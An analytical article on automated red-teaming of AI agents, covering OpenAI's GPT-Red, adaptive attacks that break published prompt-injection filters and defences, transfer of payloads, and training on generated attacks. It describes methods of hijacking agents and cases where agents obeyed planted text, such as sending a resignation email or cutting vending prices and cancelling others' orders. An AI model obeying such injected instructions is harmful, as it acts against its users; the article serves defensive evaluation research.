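In MUZZLE, AgentVigil and IterInject, the attacking model reads about its last failure and writes a new attack, but each search starts with the same unchanged model. OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, retains what it learns. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually becomes more likely to do what scored well. The models GPT-Red attacked could train at the same time, so an attack that worked early on might stop working later.

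Earlier work also trained automated attackers. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues addressed such attackers' tendency to produce attacks that are either varied or effective, but rarely both. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained attacker and defender together, because an attacker that practises on a fixed model learns attacks that soon become obsolete.

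OpenAI had also trained an attacker against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this attacker sent draft injections to a simulator, which returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI hides this reasoning from the public, so the attacker had an advantage over outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send her resignation to her chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but still expected that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

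GPT-Red extends this approach to many kinds of agent and uses far more computing power. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) put the total at roughly what OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model.

### What the attacker controls

Most training scenarios began as ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, handling email or editing code. To turn a task into an attack scenario, software picks a point where the defending model will read outside content. GPT-Red may change only that content, which is either one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It can't alter the system prompt, the way a tool works or the user's instruction files. With the bug-report agent, it could rewrite the stranger's report but not the maintainer's instructions.

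GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content that it will replace. It can then try drafts on the defender, up to a limit. The feedback may include the defender's whole run, the verdicts of judging models, and the probability the defender gave to each token. GPT-Red can use these probabilities to tell when a failed draft came close, so they could guide a search as JAW's progress score does. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because GPT-Red never sees the defender's parameters, but few outsiders attacking a finished product would get this much information.

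GPT-Red starts with much less information about its target than JAW does. It has no capability profile and learns which attacks work through practice.

Programs and judging models also check that each attack stays within the scenario's limits, for example on length or format, and an invalid attack gets no reward. Without this rule, GPT-Red could learn to win by changing things a real outsider couldn't reach, and its attacks would be useless for training a defence.

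### What each side is rewarded for

Each round of training has the same steps:

1. Software chooses a scenario, a defending model, the place for the attack and a goal, such as leaking a key.
2. GPT-Red writes drafts, tries them on the defender and submits one final attack. The practice runs don't count towards the result.
3. If the attack is valid, software inserts it and the defender carries on with its task.
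4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's original task.
5. The training software updates both models.

The defender has to complete the user's task because it could otherwise earn full marks by refusing to do anything.

In smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues, where both sides kept learning, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new kind of attack, fell as the defender learned to resist, and rose again when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking defenders from almost every stage of training. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good mainly against that defender. Defenders also improved more when the attacker kept learning than when it was fixed. But these experiments mostly involved users trying to override a system prompt,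 so the results may not apply as well to agents.

Attackers trained against a single defender also often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders to keep the attacks varied. In one experiment, an early attacker trained against nine fixed models, and the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacker had learned to probe each model for its own weaknesses. Maintainers therefore have reason to run a new search for attacks against the model they use, since old attacks on a different model may not reveal the same weaknesses.

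### GPT-Red against human testers

GPT-Red's best-known result comes from OpenAI's internal rebuild of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The scenarios and goals differed from those in training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model they started from when training GPT-Red. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it on the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could try drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still. So a good part of GPT-Red's advantage came from trying drafts on the target rather than from training, and this also seemed to help MUZZLE most.

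The 13% figure for human attackers is hard to interpret. The announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success rate and take the human attacks from the competition's dataset. If 13% is an average over many human attacks, it shouldn't be compared with the success rate of the final attacks that GPT-Red chose after testing. The share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded would probably be higher.

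The scenarios also fix where the payload goes and what it should achieve, and people may be better than GPT-Red at choosing both. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

A second test measures the effect of training more cleanly. The target was Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without this training were each given ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Both could choose which task to attack next and apply what they learned on one task to another. Each made three independent runs. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Both had the same tools and access, so the difference should come from training. Ten tasks and one small target model are too few to show how large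 the difference would be for other tasks or targets.

### From a simulation to a live vending machine

An AI agent from Andon Labs runs Vendy, a vending machine in OpenAI's office, as a small business. The agent talks to customers in Slack, a workplace chat service, and can change prices, order stock and manage customers' orders. OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised on a simulated agent, then attacked the real one and achieved all three goals.

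GPT-Red had a written description of the system and a simulation that closely resembled the live agent, but not full details of the agent's model or the software around it. Together, the description and simulation served the same purpose as JAW's analyses. The description covered what the agent was for and how people used it. In the simulation, GPT-Red could see which tool calls a message caused and work out which tools the agent had and how to get a complete action from them. If it could observe whether a message got past a warning, it didn't need to know the warning's exact wording. It could also fail repeatedly there without anyone in the office noticing odd messages in Slack.

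The main difference from JAW is that OpenAI supplied this context. A customer of a privately run shop has no public workflow to copy, and a simulation built from their own observations would be less accurate. The test shows that attacks can transfer from a close simulation to a live agent, but not how close the simulation has to be, because OpenAI reports no comparison in which GPT-Red had a worse simulation or none. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of attempts on either agent, so there is no success rate to compare with other tests.

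Enforcing the machine's minimum price in software caps the loss on each item. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends going further and checking every tool call against the authenticated user's permissions. Then a customer couldn't cancel someone else's order, even by convincing the model that he was allowed to. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities and said in July that new safeguards were in testing.

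### What the 0.05% figure measures

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to improve its own models. The company trained GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, partly on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI reported that Sol, the most capable of the three, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and that the training did not affect the model's ordinary abilities.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. The system prompt might tell the model to keep a PIN secret, and the user tries to get it anyway. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a bug report. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded more often. TechRepublic gives their success rates as 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The rate for Sol is about 75 times its rate for direct injections.

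OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both rates as the number of successes divided by the total number of queries to the defending model. GPT-Red uses some of those queries to gather information or compare variants, so the rate per query could be low even if it eventually succeeded in many scenarios.

The 0.05% result also may not hold for other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still adjust its drafts during the test, which makes the test harder than replaying old attacks. But a new attacker, or GPT-Red after another round of training, might find attacks unlike any in GPT-5.6's training. This seems plausible because OpenAI reports that scaling up the training kept revealing new attacks that succeeded against existing models.

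Wallace and colleagues did test GPT-5.6 on material kept out of its training. They trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. These attacks are unusually strong by design, so the failures don't predict how often an ordinary attack would succeed. Still, failure rates between 11% and almost 50% are much higher than 0.05%, and even these attacks came from GPT-Red.

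The test could also overstate how often these attacks would succeed against a deployed agent, because OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in a product.

### Checks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the tests, and all the GPT-Red figures come from OpenAI itself.

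The closest thing to an outside check comes from the IPI Arena, a recurring public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was one of its rounds. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built the arena with British and American government institutes and several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. People write the attacks, and Gray Swan collects successful ones into a benchmark that testers can run against newer models.

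OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on such benchmarks. OpenAI's results appear in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's.

| Test | Who attacked, and with what knowledge | What the success rate counts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, published by OpenAI | GPT-Red, which knew the rules to break and could try drafts on the model | Each query | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05%, GPT-6 Astra 0.01% |
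| Indirect injections, published by OpenAI | GPT-Red, which knew the scenario and could try drafts on the model | Each query | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, published by OpenAI | People in earlier competitions, whose attacks nobody revised for these models | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%, GPT-6 Astra 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, quoted by Schneier on Security | People in earlier competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%, Claude Opus 5 2.0% |

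The most awkward result for OpenAI is that GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's tests. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 was more robust than every earlier model. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so some of the benefit may have come before GPT-5.6. Anthropic also sells a competing product and had no reason to look for the settings that suited Sol best. But the simplest explanation is that training against GPT-Red improved robustness to its attacks more than to attacks by people.

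The robustness ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models also changes with the attacker. Luna resisted GPT-Red's indirect attacks best and Sol worst, but Sol was the most robust in Anthropic's test. A company choosing between the models based on one published figure could easily pick the wrong one.

GPT-5.6's perfect score against older human attacks did not carry over to newer ones. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against the model, and none succeeded once they had corrected a grading error. The benchmark in OpenAI's later system card uses 1,810 attacks from rounds held in early 2026, and at least one of 15 attacks succeeded in 27.0% of cases on average. The newer attacks may be better, or the newer scenarios may be harder.

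GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after further training against automated attackers, did better on both kinds of test. From Sol to Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell by a factor of about 18, while that of Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of about three. The two factors aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on single queries and the other on sets of 15 attempts. They suggest that Astra's training also helped against human attacks, though probably by less than OpenAI's internal figures imply.

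Claude Opus 5 looks stronger than Astra on these numbers, but the two rows of the table aren't directly comparable. Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, so the attacks or settings must have differed. Opus 5's rate was about a tenth of Sol's in the same test, and Astra's was about a third, which is tentative evidence that Opus 5 is harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against its browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will face, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which needs to be tested separately.

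Developers may also know these benchmarks well. After the 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer all the attacks on its own models, to support robustness research. If the organisers do the same after later rounds, a model may be tested on attacks quite similar to those it was trained on.

Fifteen attempts is also a small number. In Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a desktop computer, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models are much more robust, but a test that stops at 15 attempts can't show how well they would resist 200.

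OpenAI could strengthen its own evidence without releasing GPT-Red. For its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI generated half of the fixed prompts with an attacker kept out of training. Doing the same for indirect injections would show whether a model that resists GPT-Red also resists an unfamiliar attacker. A three-week public bounty described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* will soon provide another such test. Gray Swan invites people to attack production agents, including the software around the model, which OpenAI's GPT-Red tests of GPT-5.6 left out.

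## Published defences retested by attackers who know them

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacker that helped train it much better than it resisted human attackers. Published defences have a similar problem, because their designers usually test them on a fixed set of payloads that predates the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported rates near zero.

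### Twelve defences and four families of attack

Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models that check text for signs of an attack. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. DataSentinel is the detector with the secret key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to the untrusted text. None of the 12 limits which tools the agent may use.

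The attacks came from four families, and Nasr and colleagues chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence. They tried a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internals, on only one defence because they consider such attacks unreliable. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they gave an attacking model the method section of the defence's paper and 32 practice sessions per case, with five drafts per session. The search attack, an evolutionary search like the one later compared with JAW, could send up to 800 queries per scenario. Against filters, it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

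The fourth family of attacks came from more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agents' reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know that some of the agents had a defence.

The table shows the search attack's results on AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
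|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

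PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, so a designer who tested only with that attack would have thought them perfect. Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack. PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, probably because PIGuard also blocked a lot of harmless text that the agent needed.

Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance with 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness to an undefended model, which fits the Gemini results but not this one. They expect that a bigger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't try one.

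The defences outside the table did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Its designers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ, another trained defence, and 98% and 100% of the time against two defences designed to stop jailbreaks. DataSentinel's designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacking model got past it and made the target perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with an undefended model.

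People did even better than the search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

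Suppose the maintainer of the bug-report agent installs a filter and tests it with 100 published payloads. Payloads come in ten styles. The filter always stops payloads in nine of these styles, but it stops those in the tenth only half the time. People who publish payloads tend to copy each other, so only two of her 100 use the tenth style. She should expect one attack to succeed, a rate of 1%.

A stranger who knows nothing about the filter can file one report in each style and then start again. Each round of ten reports gives him a 50% chance, so his chance of at least one success in five rounds is

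1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Once a report works, the stranger can drop the other nine styles and succeed about half the time. The maintainer's 1% figure was correct for her collection of payloads, but it depended on how rare the tenth style was in that collection, and the stranger can use any mixture he likes.

Designers make the problem worse if they look at the fixed payloads while building the defence, because the defence may then detect little else.

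A fixed attack can also be too weak to test a defence. AgentDojo's standard payload never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so every defence in the table would get a perfect score on that test, and so would an undefended agent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same result for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended agent.

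However, some of the increase in the table must come from the attacker having more tries rather than from adapting. The fixed attack is a single template, while the search counts as successful if any of its 800 queries works.

### Adapting to the defence or just trying harder

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to isolating how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Two of the defences didn't suit the Llama agent, which left 14 combinations. The attacker had full access to the model, the defence and the prompts, and used gradient-based methods to succeed in more than half of the cases in every combination.

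One of the eight defences is a filter that measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to a language model. It should work well against gradient-based attacks because they often produce gibberish. Another is a model that paraphrases untrusted text before the agent reads it. For each of these two, Zhan and colleagues compared payloads optimised against an undefended agent with payloads optimised against the defence.

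| Defence and agent | Payload optimised without the defence | Payload optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both attackers had access to the model's internals and used similar methods, so most of the difference should come from taking the defence into account. Zhan and colleagues also tried each attack on the other defences, and in most cases the attack built for a particular defence worked best against it.

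The search was also tested against the MELON defence on a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B. It succeeded in 76% of scenarios even without any information about MELON, and in 95% when given full details of the paper and the implementation.

Zhan and colleagues' results are limited because the models are small and old and the attacks faced only one defence at a time. The payloads also controlled only the agent's first step, so they did little for the second step of a data theft, in which the agent sends the data out. On Vicuna, the second step's average success rate rose only from 64% to 75%, while the first step's rose from 48% to 90%.

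### Attacks rarely transfer between model families

An attacker who can't practise on his target might practise on a model he can download and hope that the payload works elsewhere. Hofer and colleagues tested this in June 2026 as part of a study of 80 task pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the main study, they attacked three models, none with an added defence. For the transfer test, they tried payloads that GCG, the gradient-based method, had produced for Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs for which GCG had already found a working payload.

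| Target | Payload written for one task | Payload written for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Three larger Qwen models | 21.7% to 24.7% | 22.3% to 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

These payloads had worked on one model but failed almost completely on most models from other developers. AgentVigil's payloads had the same weakness. A company that tests its agent with somebody else's successful payloads could therefore measure a very low attack success rate without having a good defence.

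Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only for GCG, though, and only from one small model. GCG's payloads contain strings of odd tokens that may exploit quirks of the model they came from. TAP's readable payloads might transfer better, but the payloads that worked on GPT-5 used a different kind of persuasion from those that worked on Qwen3-4B, which is some reason to doubt it.

When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradients with random choices of tokens, the attack did about as well (roughly 33% against 25%, on two of AgentDojo's four domains). The model that wrote TAP's payloads mattered much more. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini, the success rate against Qwen3-4B of payloads meant for many tasks rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. Anyone can rent such a model, so this part of an attack gets easier whenever a developer releases a better one.

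### Whether such attackers are realistic

The attackers in these experiments may have had advantages that few real attackers have. Outsiders don't normally see a filter's confidence score or the probabilities a model assigns to its output. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker was also a private model without safety training, which most criminals can't get. Ma and colleagues call the study a valuable test of the worst case, but note that people often helped produce the attacks, which makes the study hard to repeat.

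Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Kerckhoffs's principle also supports them, since a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance or on a secret prompt.

The measured budgets mostly support the reply. Across all the models and defences that the search attacked, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, and going beyond 100 to 200 queries rarely helped. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they make the attacks look somewhat easier than they were. The numbers are still small, but they matter for testers because a limit of ten iterations, which JAW's baselines received, might have ended many of these searches too early. Hofer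 and colleagues' runs of TAP each took about 0.6 hours on a single graphics processor and also required paying for GPT-5. On a live project, 110 strange bug reports would probably attract attention, but an attacker with a private copy can avoid this by testing there.

Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who didn't know which defence the agent had or what the user had asked for. The attacker learned only how often each payload worked, and had six rounds to improve it, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the new versions. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI.

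These rates are far below the 71% and 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard and Protect AI. The two studies used different models and measured success differently. Ma and colleagues count how often one payload works across several users' tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues count whether any payload works in a given scenario. But the smaller budget and lack of feedback probably explain part of the gap. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the uninformed attacker succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time.

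The objection is partly right about the size of the numbers, since a success rate above 90% doesn't predict what an attacker without inside knowledge will achieve. It weakens the conclusion much less, because such an attacker, given six rounds of revision, still beat a filter that had a perfect score on the fixed test.

### Defences that limit the agent in software

Code-level defences have held up best so far, but they have faced less demanding tests. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. This was reasonable, because a payload that arrives later can't add a call to the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. But five of the researchers also helped design CaMeL, which makes independent tests especially useful.

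Ma and colleagues included four code-level defences:

- **CaMeL** also tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks this before a tool can use it.
- **ROPE** allows a sensitive input to a tool only if its value can be traced back to the user.
- **Progent** has a language model write rules about which tool calls are allowed, and software enforces them.
- **DRIFT** restricts the agent to a plan based on the user's request, and has a language model look for conflicting instructions.

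On GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Five of the ten defences had kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero on that model, and Progent was the only one of these that the adaptive attack didn't weaken. The success rate against DRIFT more than doubled on every model, though on GPT-4o-mini it rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to DRIFT's language model, which can be fooled in the same way as a filter. They rate CaMeL as the most effective defence overall.

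The advantage of these designs was clearest when users' requests were vague. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent has to take its instructions from the list, and a payload can pass for another item. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 54.2% of such tasks, compared with 17.3% of tasks in which the user specified everything. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the rate was at most 11% for every kind of task. For many vague requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read information, which stops the attacker from changing anything but may also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted.

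The defences differed widely in how much they reduced agents' completion of ordinary tasks. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models. DRIFT lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7. *AutoDojo* has six authors, four of whom also designed ROPE, so ROPE's good result needs independent confirmation.

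An attacker who doesn't know the defence and has six rounds is also much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues recommend. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested an attack designed specifically for Progent, using a payload template written to mislead the language model that updates Progent's rules. On an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The attack designed for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

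An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably not a good attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to make the payload look safe to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. The averages include a group of office tasks in which no attack worked even without a defence. Without that group, the three rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of users' tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and required about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and they describe the results as preliminary.

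*INFUSE* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that work through a shell. It adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to these agents, and neither adaptation clearly reduced the attack success rate. In nine of ten comparisons, the confidence interval overlapped with that of the undefended agent. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, and its version of CaMeL only checked commands rather than implementing the full system. The difficulty is probably that a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so rules loose enough for ordinary work also leave room for an attacker. Coding agents usually have a shell, so this result is the most worrying one for their owners.

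Even a code-level defence that works as designed doesn't stop every attack. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways in which information could leak from it indirectly, and they don't claim to stop a payload that only makes the agent write a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues consider the hardest cases to be those in which untrusted text is supposed to decide what the agent does. The bug-report agent is an example. Software can restrict it to a fixed list of labels, but a stranger's report could still get it to mark a serious bug as a duplicate without any tool call breaking the rules.

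## PIPETTE and AutoPI: why more successful attacks can teach less

Developers also train models on the attacks that their tests find, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a case in which training on a larger collection of working attacks produced a less robust model.

### The larger collection that taught less

He et al. compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, *PISmith* (2026) and the older RL-Hammer. Each attacked an agent running Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every payload that worked. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working payloads. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

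The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither collection contained: TAP, an evolutionary search, and a fixed set called ChatInject. They repeated the experiment with Llama-8B and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column gives the results for PIPETTE's own attacker.

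| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's payloads | PISmith's payloads | PIPETTE's payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. On Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 payloads), so those comparisons are little evidence about the effect of size. The two Qwen comparisons had opposite results. Even the gap between 19 and 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the models were equally robust and the tests independent. The model trained on RL-Hammer's payloads also completed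 fewer ordinary tasks (53 of 97, against 59), so it may have resisted some attacks by doing less. The experiment does show that two-thirds more attacks brought no clear benefit.

### How a search gets stuck on one technique

PISmith and RL-Hammer both write a group of payloads for the same task and try each one on the target. A payload's reward r is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The training software then calculates

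A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. A positive A makes the attacker more likely to write similar payloads. If 4 payloads in a group of 16 work, each success gets about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success with a new technique gets the same 1.73 as the hundredth variation on an old one, and the old technique is the safer bet. The attacker therefore tends to repeat it, a failure known as mode collapse. A model trained on the results may see thousands of payloads and learn to resist only a few techniques.

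Both attackers have a mechanism meant to keep payloads varied, but it measures variety in wording. RL-Hammer tested rewards for using different sequences of words and for distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters and phrasing or by adding irrelevant text. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus shrinks once enough payloads work, so the incentive to explore weakens just when the attacker has found something it can repeat. This is less of a problem for PISmith's original purpose, which is to find any successful attack against strong defences.

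Comparing whole texts is also misleading because names and account numbers change with the task. Two payloads can use the same technique with almost no words in common, and one payload can combine several techniques. Beutel and colleagues, who rewarded an attacker for variety in 2024, also found diversity hard to measure and included example attacks alongside their scores.

He et al. tried to measure attack technique directly. One language model describes how each payload redirects the agent, without the task details. An algorithm condenses these descriptions into 32 recurring techniques, and a second model rates from 0 to 1 how fully those techniques explain a new payload. On ChatInject's payloads, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell early in training, while PIPETTE's reached 0.60 and 0.77.

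The fall is odd, because a growing collection can't lose a technique. He and colleagues suggest that repeated techniques crowd out rare ones when the algorithm builds its list. If so, the score partly measures how common each technique is. They haven't compared the ratings with human judgements, and they don't claim narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

The same team's earlier *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that expanding the training data with generated attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

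### Rewarding new techniques and checking each action

PIPETTE's attacker keeps the ordinary reward for success and adds another for coverage:

coverage reward = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the payload works and 0 otherwise, and E is the rating of how well the known techniques explain it. A working payload with an E of 1 earns nothing extra, while one with an E of 0.25 earns an extra 0.75. Multiplying by s prevents the attacker from earning the reward with strange text that doesn't work. PIPETTE rebuilds its list of techniques every 25 training steps, because otherwise the attacker could keep repeating one new technique. It also keeps the old entries so that the attacker can't earn the reward by going back to them.

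PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.5% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and produced 8,299 payloads, more than PISmith did. Its collection gave the best result in every row of the table, so a large collection isn't a disadvantage if it is varied. But PIPETTE's attacker also worked on 12 tasks per training step, while the other two worked on 4. Over 250 steps, it made 3,000 visits to the 560 tasks, while each of the others made 1,000. He and colleagues didn't run their attacker without the coverage reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the reward explains.

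The other half of PIPETTE trains the defending model to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. Unlike PACE, which runs a similar check in software outside the model, PIPETTE relies on the model's own reasoning, so a good enough payload could still get past the check.

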